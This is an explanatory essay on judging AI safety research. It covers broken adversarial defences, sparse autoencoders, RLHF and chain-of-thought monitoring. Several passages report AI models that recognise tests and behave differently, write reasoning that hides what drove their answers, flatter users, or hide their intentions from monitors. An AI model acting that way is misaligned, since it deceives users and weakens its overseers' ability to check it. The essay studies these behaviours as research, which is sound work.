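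A forecaster who had given every finding a 5% chance of a licence would have a Brier score of 0.047, far better than the 0.25 for saying 50% each time. But neither forecaster distinguishes the findings that will succeed from those that won't. When success is rare, a low score is impressive only if it is lower than the score for always forecasting the base rate.

Daniel Benjamin and others (2022) asked the lead investigators of clinical trials, soon after they had registered them, how likely each trial was to meet its main goal, recruit enough patients and finish on time. Their Brier scores, where lower is better, were 0.25, 0.38 and 0.52. An outsider who answered 50% to every question would have matched them on the main goal and easily beaten them on recruitment and timing. Trials that were given better odds of meeting the main goal did tend to meet it more often. Since the investigators'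 main fault was optimism, a funder could learn something from the order of applicants' forecasts while lowering all the numbers.

### What carries over to AI safety

Applicants' optimism and the noise in small panels probably affect AI safety too, because they arise whenever a few people judge uncertain work, sometimes their own. The noise may be harder to reduce there, because a specialised topic may not have 12 independent experts.

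The figure of five licences in 101 doesn't carry over to AI safety. Regulators demand trials before they license a drug, whereas a company can put a safety technique into a product within months, whether or not it works. Counting the techniques that companies have adopted would therefore overstate how many succeed. A better base rate for lie detectors would be the share of earlier detectors that kept most of their accuracy when outsiders tested them.

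The studies of AI ideas are closer in subject, but they test predictions of which method will do best on a benchmark, which doesn't show that the method is safe. A method that does well on a fixed benchmark may fail once attackers adapt to it. Even without an attacker, a ranking can reverse on a harder test, as it did for the lie detectors that Cooney and colleagues compared. An expert who predicted the first ranking correctly could still have been wrong about the second.

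None of these studies scored forecasts of whether a safety technique would hold up outside the setting in which its developers tested it. The closest was the test by Wen and colleagues, whose alignment topic had at most 12 pairs. In 2021, the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts of progress on four benchmarks. A year later, progress had fallen short of the forecast on only one of them, which measured how well image classifiers resist pictures altered to fool them. This is a single benchmark, and the forecasters were predicting the progress of a whole field rather than whether one method would succeed. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that safety properties will improve as fast as abilities.

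### Writing a forecast that someone can check

A reviewer who calls the lying detector "promising" can never turn out to be wrong. A date helps, but it isn't enough. Anthropic's goal that interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, should reliably detect most model problems by 2027 leaves room to argue about "reliably" and "most". A forecast about the invented detector could instead read:

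> If the team receives its grant by 1 March 2027, its detector has a 25% chance of reaching a balanced accuracy of at least 70% by 1 March 2028 on at least ten models that outside researchers have trained to lie. The team will fix the alarm threshold before it sees those models, and an outside researcher, named today, will run the test.

This forecast adds a probability to the earlier milestone. It lapses if the grant does not arrive, since it concerns what the money would achieve. The rule about the threshold prevents the team from tuning the threshold on the test, and it makes a badly placed threshold count as a failure. The reviewer should also record how she arrived at the 25%. She might start from the scores of existing detectors and explain why she expects further improvement to be hard. A second forecast, more informative about safety, could give the chance that the detector still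 reaches 60% after someone has trained a model to evade it.

Ten forecasts are enough to expose gross overconfidence. If a reviewer's 80% forecasts were well calibrated, four or fewer out of ten would come true less than 1% of the time. Telling a true 10% from a true 20% takes about a hundred forecasts, and no reviewer of safety research is likely to have that many results soon. A funder can collect that many sooner by pooling a panel's forecasts and by asking about results that arrive within weeks, such as whether a detector will pass the bracketed-sum test.

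The funder will still see only how the projects it paid for turn out, which is the problem Lindner and Nakamura described. It could reduce this problem by also paying for the bracketed-sum test on a few randomly chosen rejected detectors. That would cost little and would begin to show whether the reviewers were right to reject them.

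## Safety methods that fell short of early expectations

Funders can judge how often safety techniques disappoint by looking at those that outsiders have retested. Two cases are fully documented. Researchers published many defences against adversarial examples, but when others retested a batch of them, most did not work. In 2024, interpretability researchers put much of their effort into sparse autoencoders, which split a language model's internal activity into readable parts. Simpler methods then outperformed sparse autoencoders in several comparisons.

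### Image defences that passed weak tests

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly to make an AI model get it wrong. For example, an altered photograph of a stop sign may look identical to the original to a driver, while an image classifier classifies it as a speed limit sign. By 2018, several teams had published defences that they expected to keep a classifier accurate even if an attacker could see all its parameters. As evidence, they attacked their own defended classifiers with standard software and reported that most answers stayed correct.

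In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) re-examined all nine defences against adversarial examples at one conference that were claimed, without a mathematical proof, to work even when the attacker had full access to the model. Seven relied on an effect the paper calls obfuscated gradients. The paper's attacks broke six of those seven completely and one partly, using only the powers that each defence's designers had allowed an attacker.

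A gradient shows how a classifier's output would change if each pixel changed slightly, and the standard software used gradients to search for harmful alterations. The seven defences disturbed the gradients, so the search failed even though harmful alterations still existed. The designers treated the failed search as proof that there were none. *Defense Through Diverse Directions* (2020) explains that such a defence only makes harmful alterations harder to find, so the classifier scores better on the test without becoming more accurate on altered images in general.

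One easily checked sign of a faulty test was that an attacker who couldn't see inside a classifier did better than one who could. The attacker who can see inside should do at least as well, because he can ignore what he sees. Athalye and his co-authors described several symptoms of obfuscated gradients, and other researchers began to treat five of them as a sufficient check. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) warned that the five symptoms do not cover every case, so a defence can pass the checklist and still have obfuscated gradients.

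By 2020, designers of new defences knew that they had to try adaptive attacks, which are tailored to the defence under test. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented all thirteen of the recent defences they examined, whose designers had tried adaptive attacks but had not tested completely. No single strategy would have worked against all thirteen, so a team could not rely on one standard program to test its defence. A team that has spent a year on a defence also has little reason to keep attacking it once it survives the team's own tests.

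Tramèr and colleagues broke all thirteen of the defences they tested, but that is a poor base rate because they chose defences that illustrated a range of strategies. The 2018 result gives a better one because it covers every defence of a certain type at one conference. A reviewer who had given each of those nine defences a one in four chance of surviving attacks by a determined outsider would have been about right.

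The two defences without obfuscated gradients were both versions of adversarial training, in which developers generate altered images during training and teach the classifier to label them correctly. This method partly held up. On a standard set of small colour photographs, the best-known version, by Aleksander Mądry and others, labelled somewhat under half of the altered images correctly, compared with about 87% of the unaltered ones. Adversarial training also protects mainly against the kind and size of alteration that developers used in training. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, adds that the method takes far more computation than ordinary training, and even more if the classifier has to be larger to benefit from it.

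Some of the defences that broke had reported higher scores than adversarial training. A funder who ranked the defences by their published results would therefore have preferred several that did not work. Adversarial training's modest score was more believable partly because the classifier had been trained repeatedly against a strong attack.

Language model developers in 2025 and 2026 have generally put several layers of defence around a core model that may remain vulnerable. Arb Research describes this approach in its late-2025 review of technical AI safety.

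### What a sparse autoencoder learns

Sparse autoencoders disappointed people even when no one was trying to defeat them. Researchers developed them because single neurons, the individual numbers in a list of activations, are hard to interpret, since most respond to a mix of unrelated words and ideas. The usual explanation is superposition, the idea that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons by storing each concept as its own pattern across many neurons, with the patterns overlapping a little.

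A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a small network that tries to recover these patterns. Its encoder turns a list of activations, x, into a much longer list, z, with one number for each "feature". Most of these numbers are zero. Each feature has its own pattern, and the decoder adds up the patterns of the features that are switched on to produce x̂, an approximation of the original activations. In the version that Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) describe in *Steering LLMs?*, training minimises

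‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₀.

The first term is the squared error of the approximation. In the second, ‖z‖₀ is the number of active features, and λ is the penalty developers set for each one. Suppose one description of some activations uses 5 features and leaves an error of 0.40, while another uses 50 and leaves 0.10. With λ = 0.01, their totals are 0.45 and 0.60, so training favours the 5-feature description. With λ = 0.001, the totals are 0.405 and 0.15, so training favours the 50-feature description.

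Researchers do not have to tell a sparse autoencoder (SAE) which concepts to look for, so it might find some they had not thought of. This was a large part of its appeal for safety work. But SAEs are trained only to reconstruct a model's activations accurately from a small number of features. Researchers hoped that these features would also make sense to people, match concepts the model really uses, and help detect lies.

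### The early findings

Anthropic's first major paper on the method, in 2023, studied a toy language model with a single layer and found features that each responded to one recognisable thing, such as Arabic script or DNA sequences. In 2024 the company applied the method to a commercial model, Claude 3 Sonnet. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, described the results in *The Urgency of Interpretability* in April 2025. The researchers found more than 30 million features and used another AI system to help label them. Some features represented subtle ideas, such as music that expresses discontent. When the researchers turned up the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model brought the bridge into unrelated conversations.

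The experiment of turning up a feature and watching the model's behaviour change was good evidence that sparse autoencoders (SAEs) had found something real, because a meaningless pattern would be unlikely to make a model keep bringing up one bridge. It was much weaker evidence that SAEs would make models safer, because nobody had compared them with another way of doing the same job. Amodei acknowledged a gap between this progress and practical value. He also thought that even a small model might contain a billion concepts, in which case the 30 million features found would be about 3% of the total.

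Other laboratories took up sparse autoencoders (SAEs). In a progress update, the interpretability team at Google DeepMind said its two main goals were to scale SAEs to larger models and to do more basic science on SAEs. Its members helped develop new designs. In *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues called SAEs an effective way to discover interpretable features.

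Most of this work measured progress by how small an error an SAE could achieve with a given number of features. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), the same team, led by Neel Nanda, called that choice a significant tactical error. Nobody could say what a lower error meant for SAEs' intended uses, or how low it had to be. Six months after Anthropic's first paper, the team felt it had learned little about whether the method could give a readable account of any activation. The designs were improving on a measure the programme had set for itself, much as Carnap's followers kept solving problems about coloured balls.

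### Comparisons with simple methods

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, January 2025) compared SAEs with other methods on two tasks, using two sizes of Google's Gemma 2 model. One task was to detect whether a text contained a concept. The other was to steer the model to work a concept into its answers while staying fluent and on topic. The 500 concepts for each setting came from a public list of labels for SAE features, so in principle every concept had an SAE feature.

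The detection score is the chance that a method ranks a random text containing the concept above a random text without it, so guessing scores 0.5. The steering score combines an AI judge's ratings into an overall score from 0 to 2.

| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| SAE, feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
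| Counting words | 0.914 | not tested |
| SAE, feature chosen by its existing label | 0.695 | 0.165 |

Difference in means is a model's average activations on texts with a concept minus its average activations on texts without it. Calculating it from a few dozen examples takes moments. Even a word count, which ignores the model's internals, detected concepts far better than sparse autoencoder (SAE) features with their existing labels.

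In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested whether sparse autoencoders (SAEs) would help someone who already had good tools. They collected 113 classification tasks, from spotting front-page headlines to judging logical entailment, and built probes with five standard methods. For each task, they picked the method that did best on validation data and scored it on separate test data. They then repeated the process with SAE probes among the options. SAE probes did best on the validation data for 14 tasks, but including them slightly lowered the average test score.

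Researchers had expected sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to do better when data were scarce, unbalanced or mislabelled, because a classifier using a few meaningful features should be harder to mislead than one using thousands of raw numbers. They found no meaningful gain in any of these cases. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they admit that they wanted SAEs to win and were "initially tricked by promising results". Each time, the advantage disappeared once they had worked hard on the simpler method.

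In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a third comparison, of methods for detecting requests from users who meant to cause harm, including requests unlike any in the training data. They predicted that a probe using only a few SAE features would do better on the unfamiliar requests because it would be less able to learn accidental patterns. An ordinary linear probe, which uses a weighted sum of activations as the lying detector does, scored 0.999 on the unfamiliar requests. Contrary to the prediction, SAE probes with about 20 features did well on familiar requests but distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones.

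The team had trained its SAEs further on chat conversations, but this closed only about half the gap. Inspecting the SAE features also revealed that only the harmless examples in one dataset contained questions, so a probe could have scored well by spotting question marks. The researchers fixed this before the comparison, which helped the linear probe as well as the SAE probes. Finding this flaw was the project's one clear success for SAEs, though Kantamneni and colleagues had found similar faults with simpler tools.

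Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues then lowered the priority of basic research on SAEs. They said they changed course because several groups had tried different tasks and found few convincing successes, and that their own result alone would not have been enough. They argued that if SAEs were a large advance, it should not be so hard to find a task where they beat the alternatives. They thought the field had invested too much in SAEs, though they did not tell everyone to stop.

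### What exactly failed?

A negative result with sparse autoencoders can support at least three conclusions: that a particular implementation fails, that sparse autoencoders fail in general, or that the whole aim of understanding a model's internals fails. People who agree on the result can disagree about which conclusion it supports.

Replacing one part of a system and rerunning the test can show whether the implementation was at fault, and AxBench includes such a test. When Wu and colleagues chose the SAE feature for each concept using labelled examples instead of the features' automatically generated labels, the detection score rose from 0.695 to 0.917, closing about 90% of the gap to the best score. Most of the failure at detection therefore came from bad labels rather than bad features. But choosing features this way did not improve steering.

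In 2026, Jørgensen and Hansen labelled SAE features by matching them to the tags that people put on posts in Stack Exchange forums, such as "baseball", and tuned the steering strength for each feature separately. On several forums' topics, SAE steering then roughly matched LoRA, a form of extra training that needs little compute. In AxBench, LoRA had scored about 0.6 on the same model, while SAE steering had scored below 0.2. The new result only partly corrects the earlier one, because prompting still did better and they kept only the 50 best matches between features and common tags. It shows that some features steer well, but this doesn't help a developer whose concept is not among them.

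The case against sparse autoencoders (SAEs) themselves rests on faults that persist across implementations. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that a linear probe did worse on an SAE's approximation of the activations than on the activations themselves, so the SAE had lost relevant information. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial data whose true features they knew, and SAEs recovered only 9% of those features. Real activations may differ from this data, but their true features are unknown, so they don't allow the same direct check. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) reports that SAEs trained from different random starting points find different features, although the broader groups of patterns that the features span are reproducible. This makes it hard to believe that any one feature is a basic unit of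 the model's computation.

Better training can reduce some faults in SAEs. An SAE can split one concept into several narrow features, or let a specific feature absorb cases that a general one should cover. In *C²R* (2026), changing the training objective reduced both problems compared with other designs of similar accuracy. It is unclear whether this makes SAEs more useful, since lower approximation error might also have seemed like an improvement without making them so.

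Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, objected in an exchange beneath the report that the DeepMind comparison did not really test SAEs. He argued that even a perfect SAE might not help a probe handle unfamiliar cases, because that depends on whether classifiers work better when they use only a few readable concepts. If they do not, he said, the result was evidence against interpretability in general. Nanda replied that a tool for understanding models should at least come close on a concept as important as harmful intent, and that a large gap suggested the SAEs had missed the right concepts.

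Marks seems right about the single experiment. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues conceded that harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case better SAEs would not have helped. They also became less sure of their reason for expecting an advantage. Marks's objection is weaker against the overall record, which includes steering and artificial data as well as probes.

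Concluding that the whole aim fails would require failures from many unrelated methods, and the evidence suggests that modest versions of it can succeed. Before Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, the model's rate of misbehaviour on existing tests had dropped to 0%. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recounts that the model had become better at recognising tests. Anthropic's researchers found a pattern of activations connected with this recognition and subtracted it, and the rate rose to about 8%. They used a simple kind of steering, and SAEs did no better. Christopher Potts, one of the researchers behind AxBench, defends the wider field in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, listing cases where studying a network's internals led to better designs. His defence is consistent with AxBench's results, because AxBench tested only some of the field's methods.

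The outlook is worse for ambitious versions of interpretability. Nanda once hoped to understand models deeply and reliably, but he now thinks this vision is probably dead, according to Wiblin's introduction to an interview with him. Marks never relied on that vision, and held that if interpretability is ever going to be useful, a vague and incomplete version should be useful already.

By late 2026, SAEs have settled into a smaller role. Nanda's team considers them powerful for discovering things nobody was looking for, such as a hidden goal, but recommends simpler tools when the target is already known. Researchers still develop SAEs, and Kantamneni and colleagues' 113 tasks have become a standard test, which *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) uses to score new designs. SAEs have also spread to other subjects. *TRAIL-UKB* (2026) applies them to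 a model of how patients' diseases develop and compares them with simpler alternatives. It is more careful than most early papers, stating that the comparison does not establish that SAEs are better when each method may use the same number of features.

### A goal for 2027 and a more modest programme

In the essay where he praised SAEs, Amodei also wrote that Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027. He said he would bet strongly that within five to ten years it would become an "MRI for AI", a scan that could diagnose problems even in very advanced models. He thought the work was urgent because extremely capable systems might arrive in 2026 or 2027, before anyone could inspect them properly.

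Nanda once counted on interpretability for highly reliable safeguards, but he argued against doing so in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*. His team's December 2025 programme therefore sets no date by which interpretability should succeed. Researchers choose a problem that matters for the safety of future systems, then a "proxy task" on today's models that would show progress towards solving it. They try the simplest methods first, including ones that don't use the model's internals. Researchers who prefer to explore freely set a time limit, typically about two weeks, and then look for a task on which their findings make a difference.

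Under these rules, someone would have run the comparisons of early 2025 much sooner. The rules would probably not have stopped a small team from studying SAEs, and they should not have, since the early findings justified further work. But they might have kept much of the field from committing to SAEs before anyone had compared them with a method as simple as counting words.

The rules also have a drawback. One commenter on the programme pointed out that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their discoveries would change the world, and thought that much of AI safety had given up on fundamental understanding. Nanda's team conceded that undirected research might produce the biggest breakthroughs and that some of the field should pursue it, but thought that too many researchers already preferred it. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* adds that judging interpretability by practical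 scores favours whatever raises the score, whether or not it helps anyone understand the model. The warning is fair, but SAE researchers had also been trying to raise a score, one with no known connection to safety.

The most substantial progress towards Amodei's goal in 2026 came from a different kind of autoencoder. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a language model to describe activations in words and another to reconstruct the activations from the description. Kantamneni and Marks, who had been on different sides of the argument over SAEs, both worked on it. The descriptions are in ordinary English, whereas the outputs of earlier tools "don't speak for themselves", according to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026).

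Anthropic used the method to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release. An early version of the model had answered an English message in Russian, and the descriptions suggested that the model had fixated on the idea that the user's first language was Russian. This led the auditors to faulty training data that paired questions translated into English with answers left in other languages. The method also picked up signs that a model suspected, but did not say, that it was being tested. According to *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, these signs appeared on 26% of the problems in a coding benchmark and in under 1% of real conversations.

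Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also ran the kind of comparison that SAEs had long lacked. They gave AI auditors a model that researchers had deliberately misaligned, and auditors with the new tool found the cause more often than those with other tools. The auditors with the new tool could succeed without seeing the model's training data. This matters because, as Marks acknowledged, a plain search of the training data had worked well in an earlier exercise with the same model, which made interpretability's success there less impressive.

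The descriptions can be wrong, however. For a text that mentions a royal dynasty, the description may name a king who appears nowhere in the text. The auditors therefore looked for recurring themes and confirmed them by other means. The method shares a weakness with SAEs because training rewards descriptions that allow an accurate reconstruction, whether or not they are true. When the researchers edited a description to change a planned rhyme from "rabbit" to "mouse", the model followed the edit only about half the time.

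As of December 2026, Anthropic uses interpretability in its audits, an advance since Amodei wrote. But it has not been shown to detect most problems reliably, because a few successful investigations don't show how many problems the auditors missed. The published evidence falls well short of the goal, though Anthropic has another year if "by 2027" means the end of 2027. Anthropic could settle the question with a larger version of the planted-deception test, in which outsiders plant fifty different problems and count how many the auditors find with and without interpretability tools.

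## Methods that outgrew weak early results

Sparse autoencoders impressed people early and then did worse than simpler methods. Neural networks, the kind of program behind every modern language model, struggled early and succeeded later. For about twenty years, many AI researchers believed a mathematical proof had shown that neural networks were a dead end. Applicants with a struggling technique like to cite such cases. Before drawing a lesson from one, a funder should ask what a fair judge could have known at the time.

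### What Minsky and Papert proved

A neural network consists of simple units joined by connections, each with a weight. A unit multiplies each signal it receives by the weight of its connection, adds up the results and switches on if the total exceeds a threshold. In the late 1950s the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt built perceptrons, networks that learned to classify patterns by adjusting their weights after mistakes. *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (Olazaran, 1991) describes one with 400 inputs, 512 intermediate units and eight outputs, in which only the weights leading to the outputs could change. Rosenblatt showed that if some setting of those weights would do a task, the machine would find one after a finite number of corrections.

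For some tasks, no such setting exists. Suppose a single unit with two inputs, each 0 or 1, should switch on only when exactly one input is 1. Its weights are w₁ and w₂, and its threshold is t.

- With both inputs at 0, the total is 0 and the unit must stay off, so t is at least 0.
- With one input at 1, the unit must switch on, so w₁ and w₂ are each greater than t.
- With both at 1, the total is w₁ + w₂, which is more than 2t and therefore more than t. The unit switches on when it should stay off.

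One extra unit between the inputs and the output solves the problem. It switches on only when both inputs are 1, and then sends −2 to the output unit, which receives a total of 1 + 1 − 2 = 0. When only one input is 1, the output unit receives 1. A threshold of 0.5 separates the two cases.

Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved much more general results of this kind in their book *Perceptrons* (1969). They thought a parallel machine was interesting only if it could combine simple, local information, and they studied networks with one layer of adjustable weights, in which each intermediate unit takes input from only a small part of a picture. Such a network cannot determine whether a picture contains an odd or even number of black squares unless at least one unit takes input from the whole picture.

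The network also cannot reliably detect whether a figure is in one piece. A long, broken figure can be drawn so that a change at either end alone would join it, but both changes together would leave it broken. If no unit receives input from both ends, each change must by itself raise the total above the threshold. Both together raise it further, so the network classifies a broken figure as whole.

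### How a limited result became a verdict

Minsky and Papert had no such proof about networks with more layers of adjustable weights. They offered "our intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile" and said that confirming or rejecting it was an important research problem. In the simple version of the story, readers mistook this judgement for a proof, the book ended neural network research, and funders later regretted it.

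Olazaran, who interviewed many of the people involved, found that the field was in trouble well before 1969. In 1961, a review by J. K. Hawkins used the two-input problem to show the limits of one layer. Hawkins knew that more layers could compute any function, but nobody had a general method for training them. Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford spent years looking for one, and he recalled that they "tried, and tried, and tried, but never succeeded". By about 1966 his group had moved on to adaptive antennas. Another group, at the Stanford Research Institute, was running out of money and switched to symbolic AI, the rival approach of programming a computer with explicit symbols and rules. Two of the three main groups had already left the field when the book appeared.

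The dispute was partly about money. Minsky told Olazaran that the perceptron researchers had been trying to get funds for bigger machines although the work did not seem to be making progress. Papert later wrote that misleading attempts at practical applications were using up funding and research effort. Readers were right to accept the book's theorem, but its advice about what to pursue rested on a hunch, and many readers gave both the same authority.

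*A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy* (Olazaran, 1996) argues that this reading prevailed because symbolic AI was gaining institutional power, and that people rewrote the history again when neural networks revived in the late 1980s. Olazaran also denies that Minsky and Papert's case was intrinsically stronger than their opponents'. That seems too strong, because several capable groups had failed to train more than one layer, which was evidence against the approach, though far from proof. Olazaran interviewed the researchers in 1989, when neural networks were fashionable again, so their admissions of failure are more credible than their claims that *Perceptrons* was irrelevant to their work.

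David Block, a colleague of Rosenblatt's, defended perceptrons in 1970 by pointing out that people can't see at a glance whether a newspaper photograph has an odd number of dots either. He complained that Minsky and Papert had mistaken a temporary step for the final design.

A fair judge in 1969 could have known that extra layers removed the limit in principle, but that researchers still lacked a way to train them. She could reasonably have refused to pay for bigger machines of the old type and still supported two or three people working on training. She could also have counted the research's uses in other fields. A learning rule that Widrow and his student Marcian Hoff had devised for neural networks was proving useful in antennas, and engineers later used it in modems and to remove echoes from telephone lines.

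### What had to change before 2012

The missing method was backpropagation. It replaces the on-off threshold with a smooth curve, so that a slight change in any weight slightly changes the output. The computer can work backwards from an error, layer by layer, to calculate how much each weight contributed to it, and adjust the weights accordingly. Several people found versions of the idea before David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made it widely known in 1986.

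Even then, neural networks took another 25 years to win over most object recognition researchers. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton entered a network with 60 million parameters in a competition to label photographs. They had trained it on 1.2 million labelled examples, using two graphics processors for about six days. The correct label was missing from the network's five best guesses 15.3% of the time, compared with 26.2% for the next best entry.

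Training that network took roughly 5 × 10¹⁷ arithmetic operations. The fastest computer of 1969 did about 36 million a second and would have needed more than 400 years. A more generous funder might have brought backpropagation forward by some years, but no grant for neural networks could have bought the computing power or the photographs. The computing power came largely from chips that manufacturers developed for video games, and the photographs were ones people later put on the internet. The judge who supported three people in 1969 would have been right about the approach but would still have waited decades for the result.

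### Learning a goal from human choices

Reinforcement learning trains a model by trial and error to earn a numerical reward. Programmers can write a formula for the reward in a game that keeps score, but not for a task such as clearing a table properly, which people can recognise more easily than define. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, had the computer learn the reward from people's choices. The method, now called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), repeats these steps:

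1. The model being trained tries the task.
2. A person watches two clips of its behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one.
3. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict such choices by giving every moment of behaviour a score.
4. Reinforcement learning adjusts the first model to earn higher scores, which produces new behaviour for people to compare.

If R₁ and R₂ are the total scores of two clips, the reward model predicts that a person will prefer the first with probability

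e^R₁ ÷ (e^R₁ + e^R₂).

If two options have equal scores, the reward model predicts a 50% chance that a person will prefer each one. A one-point lead raises the chance for the higher-scoring option to about 73%. When people's choices don't match these predictions, training changes the scores. The reward model can then score millions of moments that no person has watched.

Christiano and colleagues tested the method on eight simulated robot tasks and seven Atari games, hiding the real score from the model. With 700 human comparisons, it nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on the robot tasks. The games were harder. With 5,500 comparisons, the model did better than ordinary training on a driving game, where people rewarded any progress towards passing a car, but it never got past the first level of Q*bert. A simulated one-legged robot also learned to do backflips, for which nobody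 had a scoring formula, from 900 comparisons in under an hour.

These results gave little reason to expect much from the method. Each result with human feedback came from a single run, the researchers themselves supplied the comparisons for the backflip, and a two-second clip of a backflip is easy for anyone to judge. The cost figures were a better sign of promise than the scores. Five hours of comparisons for a game cost about $36 at the minimum wage, compared with $25 for computing, so the cost of human judgement was no longer the obstacle to using the method on larger problems.

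In some of the experiments, a program that knew the real score made the comparisons in place of people. When all of its comparisons came from the start of training, the reward model captured only part of the goal. In the table-tennis game Pong, for example, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and kept up the same rally endlessly.

### Was it a success for safety or for products?

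In 2022 Long Ouyang and others at OpenAI used RLHF to make a language model follow instructions. Contractors wrote examples of good answers for the model to imitate, then ranked the model's answers to provide training data for a reward model. People preferred answers from the resulting InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those from GPT-3, which had 175 billion. InstructGPT also invented facts less often, though it still made simple mistakes and followed many harmful instructions. Later that year OpenAI released ChatGPT, which it trained in a similar way.

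The method clearly worked at getting models to do what users ask. Some safety researchers still regret it, arguing that it turned an awkward text predictor into a product, which drew money into AI and sped up the arrival of systems that nobody knows how to control. Christiano defended the work in January 2023. He thought that other methods, such as imitating good answers, would have made models nearly as useful without it, and that researchers could not make much progress on harder problems of oversight until they had a basic solution.

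Much of this disagreement is about how quickly companies would have built popular chatbots without RLHF, which nobody can test. Christiano's second point is easier to assess. AI debate, which he helped propose the year after the 2017 Atari experiments, aims to give RLHF better judgements, so RLHF did lead to research on harder problems. The critics have a point too, because a forecast that a technique will work doesn't cover what else people will do with it.

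Stephen Casper and others listed the limits of RLHF in 2023, separating those that better practice could reduce from those fundamental to the method. People make mistakes when they are rushed, and they cannot evaluate work that is beyond them. A single reward model cannot represent people who want different things, and even a good one contains errors that training will exploit. Casper and his co-authors concluded that developers need other safeguards alongside RLHF.

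Later evidence supported some of these worries. In 2024 Jiaxin Wen and others gave people a few minutes to check a model's answers. After RLHF, the model was no more accurate, but people accepted its wrong answers more often, by 24 percentage points on questions about long texts and 18 on programming. In 2025 OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update that flattered users, and said that a new reward based on users' thumbs-up ratings had probably contributed.

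RLHF was therefore worth supporting in 2017, and there is now good reason to accept that it makes models more helpful. Relying on it alone is reasonable only where people can tell good work from bad, as they could with the backflip. The Pong experiment had already shown that an agent can learn the wrong behavior, in that case an endless rally, when the reward model misses part of the goal.

### Reading a model's written reasoning

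A language model can work through a problem in writing before it answers, and researchers call this text its chain of thought. In 2022 Tamera Lanham proposed that developers supervise models by reading their chains of thought. The idea was speculative, because a model's written reasoning might not be what produces its answer. In 2023 Miles Turpin and others showed models multiple-choice questions whose correct answer was always "(A)". The models became more likely to answer "(A)" on new questions, and they wrote plausible justifications that did not mention the pattern.

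At the end of 2023, a fair judge would have had good reason to doubt the technique. Its prospects improved mainly because the models changed, as developers began using reinforcement learning to train them to reason at length before answering. *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026) dates OpenAI's first convincing results with this approach to mid-2023. When a model needs the written steps to solve a hard problem, a reader has a better chance of seeing what it is doing. By April 2026, reading these steps had become an important part of OpenAI's safety strategy, according to *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026).

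In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) described the opportunity to monitor a model's written reasoning for signs that it intends to misbehave as new and fragile. They thought the method showed promise, though it misses some misbehaviour, as every known method of oversight does. They recommended more research and investment, but alongside existing safety methods, and asked developers to consider how their decisions might make the reasoning less informative. This is a good way to recommend a young technique because it encourages people to pursue it while limiting how much they rely on it.

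*Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) describes the opportunity to monitor a model's reasoning as fortunate rather than inevitable, and lists some ways to lose it. Developers may penalise a model for what it writes in its reasoning, which can teach it to hide its intentions. They may accidentally let the reasoning influence a grade, or build models that do more of their thinking in internal numbers than in words. The paper studies a further cause, a reward that fails to capture what developers want.

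Earlier in 2026, OpenAI still found its models' reasoning generally easy to monitor, but warned that this might not last. In September, Constantin (2026) reported in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that safety researchers thought OpenAI's newest model did less of its reasoning in visible text. Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, had co-signed the 2025 paper asking developers to evaluate and report how easily their models' reasoning can be monitored.

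OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle* (2026), published in November, supports the same conclusion. It examined how well models solve problems without writing out their reasoning and how well they can control what they write. Models that are better at predicting text are also better at reasoning without writing, and reinforcement learning can increase their control over what they do write. The researchers acknowledge that neither measure shows directly how often a monitor would miss something, but they conclude that models will become harder to monitor by reading their reasoning as they become more intelligent. If so, ordinary progress in AI weakens the technique, and improving the monitor will not be enough to keep it working.

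In December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) reported on the UK AI Security Institute's pre-release tests of leading models in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*. Many of the properties that make models possible to monitor were weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. The tests complement OpenAI's study because they track successive models and are run outside the companies that build them. In its summary, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (AISI, 2026), the institute calls oversight ever more critical for safety.

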